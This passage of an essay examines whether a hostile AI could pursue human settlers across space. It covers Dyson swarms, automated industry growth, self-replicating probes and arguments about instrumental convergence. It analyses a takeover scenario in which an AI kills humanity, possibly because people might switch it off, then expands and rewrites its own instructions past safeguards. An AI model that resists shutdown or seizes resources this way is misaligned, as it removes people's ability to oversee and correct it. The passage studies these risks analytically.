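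Heat is another difficulty. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core might be a problem, but so would cooling its surface. Near the end of their schedule, the collectors would be sending about 5 × 10^23 W to Mercury. If nine-tenths of that became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 18,000 K to radiate that heat away, three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Even if orbiting factories did all the processing and lifting wasted only a tenth of the energy it used, Mercury would still reach about 5,900 K. Keeping the surface at 1,000 K, cool enough for rock to stay solid, would stretch the work to about 1,100 years.

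Thinner collectors would avoid most of this heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by lightweight struts, is more likely than half a millimetre of iron. A swarm weighing a fiftieth as much would need a fiftieth of the rock, which would cut the cooling time to about 20 years. Heat therefore doesn't rule out building a Dyson swarm within decades, though it does rule out the published schedule for removing half of Mercury.

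Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as each round of collectors can power the next. That is true for their question, which was whether aliens could have spread between galaxies over billions of years. But for people trying to escape an AI, the difference between 30 and 500 years could decide whether they had somewhere to go.

### Chips, construction and testing

The strongest objection is that nobody knows how a self-replicating system could make all its own parts, especially computer chips. A Dyson swarm could not depend on chips from Earth, because even one gram per thousand square metres of collector would add up to more than 40 trillion tonnes. The chip industry would have to grow in space along with everything else.

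Chipmaking is among the hardest industries to reproduce. It needs extremely pure materials, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. ASML relies on specialised makers of lasers, mirrors and thousands of other components. A lunar factory that could make everything except those machines would stop growing once its imported ones reached full capacity.

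Binder's readers disagreed about how much this would slow an automated economy on Earth. One commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thought advanced chip production could well be the main constraint. Binder replied that chip-making needs only a small part of the economy's machinery, and that builders can compensate for long lead times by starting more factories at once. The commenter answered that this depends on whether extra money can speed up such a complex industry. Binder acknowledged that a chip shortage might not show up in the economic data because chips are counted within a broader category, and wrote in the fourth part that chips and complex machinery could plausibly limit growth more than energy does.

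Another commenter suggested that older, coarser chips would be easier to produce in large numbers. This is a good partial answer because a digger or solar collector does not need a very advanced processor. An advanced AI probably needs one, but it could direct the work from computers on Earth, whose signals reach Mercury in minutes.

An AI that thinks faster could finish designs sooner, but it would still have to wait for physical processes. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week, because a stronger current spoils the metal. Solar fields produce no power at night. Binder's design for cheap batteries relies on a catalyst that would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. An AI might think of a thousand candidate catalysts in an afternoon, but it would have to run them for months to find out which ones last. Simulation and accelerated testing can save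 some of that time, but they risk missing a slow fault that would then appear in every copy.

Factories also take time to build, usually one or two years. Binder gives Tesla's factory in Shanghai, finished in 168 days, as an example of the best current practice. The faster an economy grows, the more growth it loses to such delays. If output could double in ten months, materials tied up for two years in an unfinished factory would sit idle through more than two doublings.

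An AI that had killed everyone would have nobody left to do the tasks its machines could not. On the day it acted, it would need machines that could do every task required to maintain and replace themselves, or enough spare parts to last until they could. An automated economy that still had people would have more leeway. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a few jobs machines cannot do would barely hold back such an economy. In Binder's example, if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers.

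### How fast robots could multiply

Several researchers nevertheless expect automated industry to grow very quickly. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold by making ordinary workers and firms perform more like the best ones and by moving office workers into manual jobs. Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots, so production speeds up as the number of robots grows. In the last stage, tiny machines do the building because they can copy themselves faster than large ones.

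Davidson and Hadshar accept that industry would grow more slowly than intelligence. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, whereas making the first million robots would take years. They expect a whole network of factories, rather than any single robot, to reproduce itself, much as the world economy already does with the help of billions of people.

The paper estimates the first doubling time in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. If all of that had gone into more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years, and the paper suggests that AI management could reduce this to about one. The second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly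 is expensive, which raises the doubling time to about a year. The paper describes its methods as rough, and its appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "on the order of a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience, with the doubling time halving after every one to five doublings. If it starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, industry's power use would match the sunlight reaching Earth in under six years instead of thirteen. By the same rule, the remaining 31 doublings to the Sun's output would take less than four months, which is impossible because cargo needs months to travel between planets. Davidson and Hadshar do limit the acceleration, because they doubt that robots would double their numbers much faster than living things do. Fruit flies can double theirs in days and rats in about six weeks.

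Binder reaches a similar starting figure from government statistics on what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. The statistics can be used to calculate how long these industries would take to reproduce themselves if machines did all the work. With the production methods of 2017 and all output reinvested, they would take about a year. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen this to nearly two years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder (2026) estimates that adapting the methods to rapid growth would shorten the time to between four and eight months. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a solar power system, a plastic film designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, that could double in ten days to a month.

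These speeds apply to an economy that already consists of the right factories. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of output to take several years. One forum user, who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that such an explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was.

The estimates are also much better evidence about the Earth than about space. American industry has air, abundant water, and ores that geological processes have concentrated. A lunar factory would lack most of these, and no statistics exist for an economy without them. The figures support the first thirteen doublings, but whether the next 31 could happen at a similar speed depends on engineering that nobody has tried.

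Ellery is optimistic about that engineering. Ellery considers the Moon an ideal base for manufacturing and argues that its materials would be enough to build a Magnox nuclear reactor, an old British design that runs on unenriched uranium. A reactor would keep a factory running through the two-week lunar night, but it would not solve the problem of chips. Ellery expects self-replicating technology soon, possibly before interstellar engines, which Ellery thinks could be practical within fifty years. But Ellery doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, because they learn from text and have no direct contact with the physical world.

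Living things are the best evidence that closure is achievable. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns, and it does this with soil, air and water. The world economy also makes all of its own parts, including chips. Complete closure is therefore possible, at least on a planet full of life and industry. No one yet knows how small a self-sufficient industry could be, or whether it could work on bare rock.

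### What has flown by late 2026

Robots are still far from running an industry by themselves. In August 2026 Binder reported that they could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models could fly drones and operate robot arms. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots of all kinds took six years.

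Computing in orbit has begun on a very small scale. On 2 November 2025, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite that carries a single Nvidia H100 chip and is about as big as a small refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. The table below compares launches with plans as of the end of July 2026, using the count in newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026).

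| Project | Satellites launched | Satellites planned |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Body | 12 | 2,800 |
| Starcloud | 1 | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin | 0 | 51,600 |
| SpaceX | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027 to find out whether its AI chips can withstand radiation in space. The company says it is going there because a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much power as one on Earth, according to Fierce Network's *Space data centers*. SpaceX's million satellites would provide 100 gigawatts of computing, according to Quartz (2026), which equals only 0.5 per cent of humanity's present energy use. Even the 100 terawatts in Musk's pay agreement would be less than three doublings above present use.

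Manufacturing in space is further behind. Borgue and Hein note that a 3D printer has made plastic parts aboard the International Space Station since 2016, and the company Planetary Resources has printed an object from powdered meteorite. All the computers in orbit came from factories on Earth. SpaceX's "self-growing city" on the Moon is still a plan.

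## Whether self-replicating probes could cross interstellar space

An industry that had outgrown the Earth could reach Mars or the asteroids with rockets much like today's. Other stars are far harder to reach. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri. To follow settlers there in 75 years, an AI would need a ship a thousand times faster, a way to slow the ship at the destination, and machines that could start an industry from local materials.

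The usual proposal is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann described such a spacecraft, and traced the idea in the scientific literature to a 1974 article by Michael Arbib. Most researchers who study these probes want to know why we haven't found any alien ones, but the same engineering applies to a probe from Earth.

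### Two very different probes

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) was the first detailed engineering study of such a probe. It scales up Project Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered ship that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. Freitas's ship would instead stop at its destination, land a 443-tonne "seed" of machinery on a moon of a giant planet, and build another ship there. Armstrong and Sandberg round the seed up to 500 tonnes and treat that as the upper limit for a replicator, because Freitas relied on such conservative technology.

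Their own replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, a figure they reach by comparison with living things. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram, but a replicator on an asteroid would have a harder job, since it would have to move about, set up its first solar collectors and extract metals from rock. Memory would add little weight, because three grams at DNA's storage density could hold all the data that humanity had stored when they wrote.

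The comparison makes a tiny replicator physically plausible, but nobody has designed one. Borgue and Hein's asteroid probe could weigh 3,000 times as much and would still have to bring its chips from Earth.

| | Freitas | Armstrong and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 443 tonnes | 30 grams |
| Means of launch | Fusion rocket | Fixed launcher |
| Mass at launch | 10.7 million tonnes | 5 kilograms to 35 tonnes |
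| Cruising speed | 12% of light speed | 50% to 99% of light speed |
| Time to first copy | 1,000 years | No estimate |

### Launch

A rocket has to carry its fuel, and it burns much of that fuel just to accelerate the rest. The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost:

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m0/m1)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m0 is the starting mass and m1 is the mass left at the end. The function tanh approaches one but never reaches it, so no amount of fuel can bring a rocket to the speed of light. Turned round, the equation gives the starting mass:

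m0/m1 = exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (u/c)]

A rocket's mass ratio grows exponentially with its total change in speed, so a ship that uses rockets both to speed up and to slow down needs the square of the mass ratio required only to speed up. In Freitas's design, stopping a 1,000-tonne payload from 12 per cent of light speed takes a 107,000-tonne ship. Accelerating that ship to 12 per cent of light speed takes a ship of 10.7 million tonnes, most of it helium-3 and deuterium.

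A fixed launcher avoids the larger of these requirements because the power source stays at home and the probe carries only the fuel it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that switch on in turn and pull the probe along. With superconducting coils, nearly all the electrical energy could in theory become motion, but they assume that half does.

If the probe could withstand a million times Earth's gravity, a gun that fired it at half the speed of light would be about 1.4 million kilometres long, nearly four times the distance to the Moon. For 99 per cent of light speed, the barrel would be more than a third as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers and particle beams would need no barrel, because they push the probe from a distance. Ellery, in *The prospect of von neumann probes*, favours a light sail driven by lasers through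 a very large lens, which would travel at perhaps a tenth of light speed. Ellery also reports Gregory Matloff's estimate that a probe relying instead on the gravity of planets for its speed would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years to travel one light-year.

### Dust and wear during the cruise

Once the probe is coasting, a speck of dust can destroy it. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a probe that can survive a grenade blast of about 800 kilojoules. If the probe is travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, a collision with a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram releases that much energy.

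Suppose space contains ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume. A probe with frontal area A that travels a distance d sweeps out a volume dA, so it can expect to meet dAρ of them. The chance that it meets none is exp(−dAρ). For one probe to arrive on average, the launcher must therefore send

R = exp(dAρ)

For the farthest galaxies within reach at that speed, d is 4.09 gigaparsecs, or about 13 billion light-years. (The paper's text has "megaParsecs" here, but its own list of distances confirms that this is a slip.) With a frontal area of one square centimetre and 2.79 × 10^−28 dangerous grains per cubic centimetre, R is about 30. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 launches per galaxy to guarantee an arrival, but at those odds all 40 probes would be lost about 27 per cent of the time. Cutting that risk to 1 per cent would take about 140 launches.

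The exponent also makes the result very sensitive to its assumptions. If either the frontal area or the density of grains were ten times larger, R would rise from 30 to more than 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the two weakest points in their design. A frontal area of one square centimetre is demanding for their heavier probes, since a 35-tonne probe made of solid uranium would have to be a needle 18 kilometres long to be that narrow. For the 500-tonne replicator, they assume the same number of launches, arguing that a bigger ship could carry better shielding. They mention a light, disposable shield that flies ahead and ionises whatever it meets, followed by a magnetic field that pushes the debris aside.

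Dust is much thicker inside the galaxy, where any human settlers would remain for a very long time. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that this dust may rule out launching their fastest probes directly from the Sun, and suggest staging posts several thousand light-years outside the Milky Way. If dangerous grains were a billion times more common between stars than between galaxies, a probe at 99 per cent of light speed would face the same one-in-thirty odds after 13 light-years.

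Dust would be much less dangerous to a slower probe. At Freitas's 12 per cent of light speed, a grain has to be about 840 times heavier to do the same damage, and grains that heavy are about 270 times rarer under the distribution of grain sizes that Armstrong and Sandberg use. Dust therefore limits a probe's speed but does not prevent the crossing. It also limits the speed of the settlers' ship, which would be a much larger target than a machine the width of a finger.

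Interstellar space may contain hazards that astronomers have not detected. Drake (1985) raised the possibility of occasional particles about a centimetre across, which could destroy a ship travelling at a few per cent of light speed. A one-gram pebble would hit a ship moving at 5 per cent of light speed with the energy of 27 tonnes of TNT. However, Drake acknowledged that studies of meteors have found no sign of such particles in the inner solar system.

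The probe's parts also have to survive the trip. Freitas's ship would reach Barnard's star in about 51 years, with at least ten working five-tonne repair robots on board. A 30-gram replicator could not carry such robots. Armstrong and Sandberg expect it to lie inert for most of the flight, which would reduce wear, but they also need it to repair minor damage from dust. It would therefore have to become active from time to time, and its power supply would still have to work. Ellery notes that Matloff also regards the stability of computer memory over such flights as an unresolved problem. These difficulties are severe for a journey of billions of years to another galaxy, but much milder for a journey of decades to a nearby star, since the two Voyager probes have worked in space since 1977.

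### Braking

A probe that arrives at half the speed of light would cross the distance between the Earth and the Sun in under 17 minutes. There is no launcher at the destination to slow it down, so it must carry its own fuel for braking, and the rocket equation determines how much it needs. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations of the mass a probe would need at the start of braking to bring their 30-gram replicator to rest.

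| Energy source | Exhaust speed | From 0.5c | From 0.8c | From 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.040c | 31 tonnes | 32 million tonnes | 2.9 × 10^24 tonnes |
| Fusion | 0.084c | 20 kg | 13.6 tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes |
| Antimatter | 0.567c | 79 g | 208 g | 3.2 kg |

Because fission turns less than a thousandth of its fuel's mass into energy, a fission rocket would have to outweigh Jupiter to bring a 30-gram payload to rest from 99 per cent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each energy source a feasible speed, with fission at 50 per cent of light speed, fusion at 80 per cent and antimatter at 99 per cent.

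The 31-tonne starting mass assumes that the rocket extracts 90 per cent of the energy in its uranium, while current reactor designs could extract somewhat more than half. At 50 per cent, the starting mass rises to about 3,400 tonnes.

With a small replicator, a fission rocket would also lose power before the end of its burn. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the rocket consumes its own structure until only the replicator is left. But a uranium reactor needs most of a kilogram of fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, even in the best arrangement. When the whole probe had shrunk to 800 grams, it would still be travelling at about 13 per cent of light speed, and its reactor would shut down. A 500-tonne replicator would avoid this problem because it could keep a full-sized reactor running to the end. Fusion doesn't depend on a critical mass, but nobody has built a fusion rocket of any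 size, let alone one that weighs a few grams. Antimatter is another possible fuel, but physicists have so far made only billionths of a gram.

A probe might also slow down with a magnetic sail, which would generate a large magnetic field that drags against the magnetic field of the galaxy ahead, using no fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg leave this out of their calculations to be conservative. If a sail slowed the probe from 0.5c to 0.1c, a fusion rocket could then stop it with a starting mass of about 100 grams instead of 20 kilograms. But no one has tried a magnetic sail at close to these speeds, and a probe whose sail failed would have too little fuel to stop.

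### What the launch would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the energy needed to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Their most energy-intensive option uses fusion and requires about 1.5 billion probes of 15 tonnes each, two for every galaxy, travelling at 80 per cent of light speed. If a Dyson swarm turned a third of the Sun's output into usable power and the launcher turned half of that into kinetic energy, launching them all would use six hours of the Sun's output, the figure in the paper's title. Launching the fission probes would use half an hour's output.

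All these figures depend on the 30-gram payload. In the rocket equation, the starting mass is proportional to the mass that has to stop, and a 500-tonne replicator is nearly 17 million times as heavy. With that payload, the six hours become about 11,400 years, the fission launches would take 938 years, and the antimatter launches would take 4,390. These are very long times for an AI pursuing a ship, although Armstrong and Sandberg are right, for their purpose, that they are negligible in the history of the universe.

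But an AI trying to catch one group of settlers wouldn't need 1.5 billion probes. Launching the 30-gram replicator in a single 15-tonne fusion probe would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years, so an AI with that replicator could give chase long before it had built a Dyson swarm. Sending the 500-tonne replicator at half the speed of light with fission brakes would require launching a probe of about 580 million tonnes. A completed swarm could supply the energy for that launch in two minutes, but at humanity's present rate of energy use it would take 26 million years.

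A heavy replicator needs less energy at lower speeds, so an AI could launch one much sooner. If a fixed launcher gave Freitas's 107,000-tonne ship its cruising speed of 12 per cent of light speed, the ship would need only its braking fuel, and an industry that used as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth could launch one about every ten days. Whether an AI can make tiny replicators therefore affects how fast and how soon it could follow people to another star more than whether it could follow them.

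### Copying

Freitas's seed would spend its first 500 years building more machinery of its own kind, growing from 443 tonnes into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. Building a ship with only the original machines would take 390,000 years. The factory would take another 500 years to build and fuel one. Thirteen kinds of robot would share the work. Miners would dig a pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius, while about 21 floating refineries at a time would collect helium-3 from the atmosphere of the nearby giant planet.

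These times depend on how quickly the machinery can reproduce itself, which Freitas and Merkle estimate at one doubling every 53.7 years. Freitas calculates that if the seed grew for 1,000 years before starting on any ships, it could then produce three every two years. If it doubled every year, as some researchers expect machinery on Earth to do, it would reach the same size in about twenty years. Making electronics could again slow this growth. Freitas assumed that a tonne of robots would produce heavy parts about 1,600 times faster than microchips. Ellery would replace chips with vacuum tubes, which are bulky but much easier to make from asteroid material. *Self replicating probes in SETI* adds that 3D printers could make neural-network circuits from a similar range of materials.

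A probe can reach people who are one flight away without copying itself. But whether it arrives with 30 grams of equipment or 443 tonnes, it has to replicate to build an industry before it can threaten an established settlement. Replication also lets probes spread beyond the range of a single flight, because each new generation starts from where the last one stopped.

### Errors in the hardware

Self-replicating probes may pass on their faults to the probes they build. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, takes this idea from cell biology. Cells make proteins with structures called ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome helps to build faultier ones. If accuracy is above a certain threshold, the errors settle at a steady level. Below it, they multiply until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.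 Kowald argues that badly cut screws and poor welds could ruin a line of probes in the same way, even if their software never changed.

A toy model illustrates the effect. Each generation of probes works 95 per cent as well as the one before, so the quality after n generations is

S(n) = 0.95^n

The time in years to make a copy is

T(n) = 425 ÷ (S(n) − 0.1)

A probe initially takes 500 years to copy itself, and this time grows without limit as quality falls towards 10 per cent. By the twentieth generation, a copy takes about 1,600 years. Travelling at 1 per cent of light speed between stars five light-years apart, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000 years. They never get beyond 225 light-years.

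If failing probes could spread only 225 light-years, that limit would protect settlers poorly. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of the Earth, so a sphere with a radius of 225 light-years would hold roughly 170,000. The limit also depends on the number of generations rather than on distance, so the same probes would get as far as 4,500 light-years if they made hops of 100 light-years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, each site launches probes at a huge number of distant targets, so the probes need only two or three generations to reach every star they can ever reach. After three generations, Kowald's probes would still work 86 per cent as well as the original.

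Kowald accepts that a sufficiently accurate probe would escape the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would bother to build one. Stricter quality control means more inspection and rejected parts, which slows copying. Builders who live for a few centuries, or even a few thousand years, would also care little about what happens in 40,000 years. An AI need not have such a short lifespan. It might still choose fast, careless copying during a chase, but it would then need only a few generations.

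There is also good reason to doubt that hardware errors must build up. People have repeatedly used tools to make more accurate ones, by measuring the results and correcting them. A probe could check its instruments against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Freitas's factory design includes robots that only test samples of ore, metal and finished parts.

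### Mutation in the instructions

Errors in the software could be more dangerous, because a probe with altered instructions might still work but do something its makers never intended. In a 1974 article, Arbib asked, "What if they start to mutate?" Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes, for fear that a mutant line would destroy its home world or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes (as reported in Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, 2011).

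Digital instructions, unlike screws, can be copied exactly. A probe could calculate a checksum, a number derived from a file, for the instructions in each new probe it built, and leave the new probe switched off if the number was wrong. Freitas's design stores the complete plans in six memories, three near the factory and three in rock vaults on the far side of the moon. To read the plans, the computer compares two of the memories and checks a third wherever they disagree.

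Each memory holds about 9 × 10^12 bits. If one bit in a billion had gone bad, a factory that relied on a single memory would copy about 9,000 mistakes. With three memories, a mistake would get through only if two of them failed at the same place. If the damage is random, the chance of any such mistake in the plans is about 27 in a million. More memories, or a repair every few years, would lower that chance further.

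Wiley also notes that filling the galaxy would take about 10^11 probes, while a person's cells divide about 10^16 times in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject this comparison because one probe would contain a great many parts as complicated as a cell. They still agree that the risk of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes. However, error correction protects only against accidental changes. It would preserve a mistake in the original plans, and it offers no protection against an AI that deliberately rewrites its own instructions.

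Several authors propose further safeguards. Ellery would give each line of probes a counter that destroys the probe's memory after a set number of copies. The counter is modelled on the one that limits how often human cells can divide. Barlow would have the nearest outposts check with Earth every hundred years whether to continue, and stop the whole programme if they received no answer for a thousand years. These safeguards would restrain a cautious human project, but an AI seeking to expand would have no reason to adopt them, except perhaps to keep control of its own copies.

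### When every step has to work

A probe can fail at launch, in flight, while braking, on landing or while copying itself. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success at each stage, it would complete all five about 3 per cent of the time. A factory that launched a hundred such probes would still produce about three successors on average.

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, is more pessimistic. In many fields where people face a series of pass-or-fail trials, the number who pass n of them falls roughly as a power of n. For example, about a quarter as many scientists publish two papers as publish one. Peacock suggests that probes would follow the same rule and that few lines of probes would spread widely, but presents this as a hypothesis that needs more study. The analogy also leaves out the replacement of lost probes. If every factory launches ten probes and two succeed, the population doubles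 with each generation even though 80 per cent of the probes fail.

Sending many probes gives no protection against a fault they all share. If the braking engine had a design flaw, a thousand identical probes would all fly past their targets. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that most steps have alternatives, such as shielding in place of extra launches, so no single technology is indispensable. An AI could send a mixture of designs, but it would have to test them. Freitas suggests fully rehearsing the copying stage in our own solar system. Braking is harder to rehearse because it has to begin at cruising speed. A test flight to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light would take more than eight years, and its report would take another four to come back.

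### How long the galaxy would take

Barlow gives a simple formula for how fast the frontier of such an expansion would move. If each hop covers h light-years, the probes travel at speed v and each stop for copying lasts T years, the speed of the frontier is

h ÷ (T + h/v)

The table applies it to a distance of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy's disc.

| Cruising speed | Length of hop | Time to copy | Time to cross |
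|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 100 light-years | 1,000 years | 11 million years |
| 0.12c | 10 light-years | 1,000 years | 11 million years |
| 0.12c | 100 light-years | 1,000 years | 1.8 million years |
| 0.5c | 100 light-years | 1,000 years | 1.2 million years |
| 0.5c | 100 light-years | 50 years | 250,000 years |

The first row shows Barlow's own scheme. With short hops, the probes spend most of their time building factories, so faster engines make little difference. The probes in the second row travel twelve times as fast as those in the first but do no better.

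Nicholson and Forgan simulated the process in a box of 200,000 stars for much slower craft, with a top speed under power of about 9 kilometres a second. A single probe that could not copy itself took about 10 billion years to visit every star under its own power, while replicating probes took about 10 million. When they also used slingshots, passing close to each star to pick up some of its motion around the galaxy, the time fell to about one million years.

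In the simulation, copying is far easier than it would be in reality. The probes collect material from the thin gas between the stars, build a perfect copy on the way and release it without slowing down. Each probe also has instant information about which stars the others have claimed. Because of that last assumption, distant probes claimed stars that nearer ones could have visited sooner, and the final 1 per cent of stars took a large share of the total time. This delay would give settlers little protection, since a better rule for dividing up the targets would remove most of it.

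From these runs, Nicholson and Forgan estimate that replicating probes could explore the whole galaxy in about 100 million years under power, or 10 million years with slingshots. The first figure cannot be right at the speed they assume, 9 kilometres a second. A probe at that speed would travel only about 3,000 light-years in 100 million years, and would need more than three billion years to cross the galaxy. The slingshot figure is more plausible because repeated boosts can bring a probe to about 1 per cent of light speed, the speed in Barlow's scheme. Wiley cites older estimates of 4 million to 300 million years.

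## Whether an AI would choose to expand

An AI that could cross interstellar space might still stay where it was built, so the reply to the insurance argument depends on a third premise, that the AI would have a reason to leave. Several writers expect that, unless their designers prevent it, powerful AI systems will become expansive, meaning that they will keep acquiring matter, energy and territory beyond their place of origin. The usual argument is that more resources would help with almost any goal an AI might have.

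### Resources as a means to almost any goal

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted" by the systems' designers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends two relevant claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would not value power stations in themselves, but more of them would let it run more computers and calculate more digits.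 Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading for such aims because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue them for good reasons without one, as most people do when they file tax returns.

The argument is stronger for space, because an AI with a self-replicating probe could expand after one successful launch. The probe's descendants would do the rest, so even a small benefit could justify the launch. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that cares only about its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, since it could use the extra material to build ever stronger defences around the planet and computers to work out how best to use it. An AI whose only goal was to look after one building on Earth would have the same reason to expand.

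Benson-Tilsen and Soares noted in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that these arguments were mostly philosophical, and set out to give them a formal model. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the claim and found much less support for it. He imagined an AI called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, and concluded that we should put the chance of Sia making choices that promote its survival or gain it resources at no more than 50%.

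Gallow's models probably don't contain any action that closely resembles gathering resources, which are useful mainly because they give an agent more options later. Real AI systems also don't get their goals at random. Companies train them to finish long and difficult tasks, and energy, money and computers help with most of those. Gallow's result is therefore a better objection to the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to gather resources than to the same claim about the goals an AI is likely to have.

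### Competition at the frontier

Bostrom's argument applies most clearly to a single AI with no serious rivals, and he concedes that strategy complicates matters when there are several. The economist Robin Hanson considers many competitors in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), and argues that the fastest expanders will fill the frontier whatever most of the others prefer. If 99 groups spread outwards at 10 per cent of the speed of light and one group spreads at 20 per cent, then after a long period the fast group will have reached twice as far as the rest, so it alone will hold the outer seven-eighths of the settled volume.

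In Hanson's model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch seeds towards other oases. The number of seeds from each colony that succeed is

G = R ÷ (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds, C is the amount each seed takes, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were greater than one at the frontier, some colonists could launch sooner or aim further, lose more of their seeds and still get ahead of the others. Competition therefore pushes colonists to take these risks until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives.

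Hanson argues that colonists at the frontier would take only what supported rapid growth, so they might leave a place with poor resources alone. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers could try to live in such a place, but Hanson warns that slower waves of colonists might follow and use what the first wave left.

The model assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, that nobody enforces property rights over empty star systems, and that the process goes on for a long time. Armstrong and Sandberg object that values would have little chance to drift in their own scheme, which needs only two or three generations of probes to reach every star. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. An AI that held all its copies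 to a single plan would avoid the competition Hanson describes, but it would still have Bostrom's reasons to expand.

A few powerful AIs might agree not to expand, but the agreement would be fragile because each could fear that another would break it. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even civilisations content to leave the universe empty might occupy it first to keep others from using it against them, and that this would take very few resources.

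### Goals that need little

Bostrom doubts that an AI would stop after achieving a modest goal. He gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. It would have no reason to stop unless checking meant giving up something it cared about.

This conclusion depends on the checks having no downside. Suppose the AI starts with a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the paperclips, and each check halves the doubt that remains. If each check subtracts a millionth of the value of success, the ninth is still worthwhile but the tenth is not. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a more direct remedy, a goal of using as few resources as possible. A small penalty for using resources, combined with a goal that can be completed, would keep an AI from filling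 the galaxy.

Such an AI would also be safer for people on Earth, so it might never create the emergency that settlement is meant to protect against. If an AI had killed everyone on Earth, its limits would have failed to protect people. If it had killed them because they might switch it off, it could have the same reason to kill people on Mars.

### Returns that shrink

Each extra star might be worth less to an AI than the one before, but even if that value fell steeply, the share of the AI's energy needed to reach another star would probably fall faster. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probe would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in five millionths of a second. If an AI valued every doubling of its energy equally, a second star would be worth as much to it as any of the 44 doublings between present human energy use and the Sun's total output.

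An AI that values future gains less the longer it has to wait for them would have a better reason to stay. Bostrom argues that such an AI would discount the resources needed to launch a probe in the distant future by the same proportion as the benefit. That is true if the benefit comes soon after the launch, but an interstellar probe delivers nothing for decades or centuries. If the AI discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, something it will receive in a century is worth less than a hundredth as much to it as the same thing received today.

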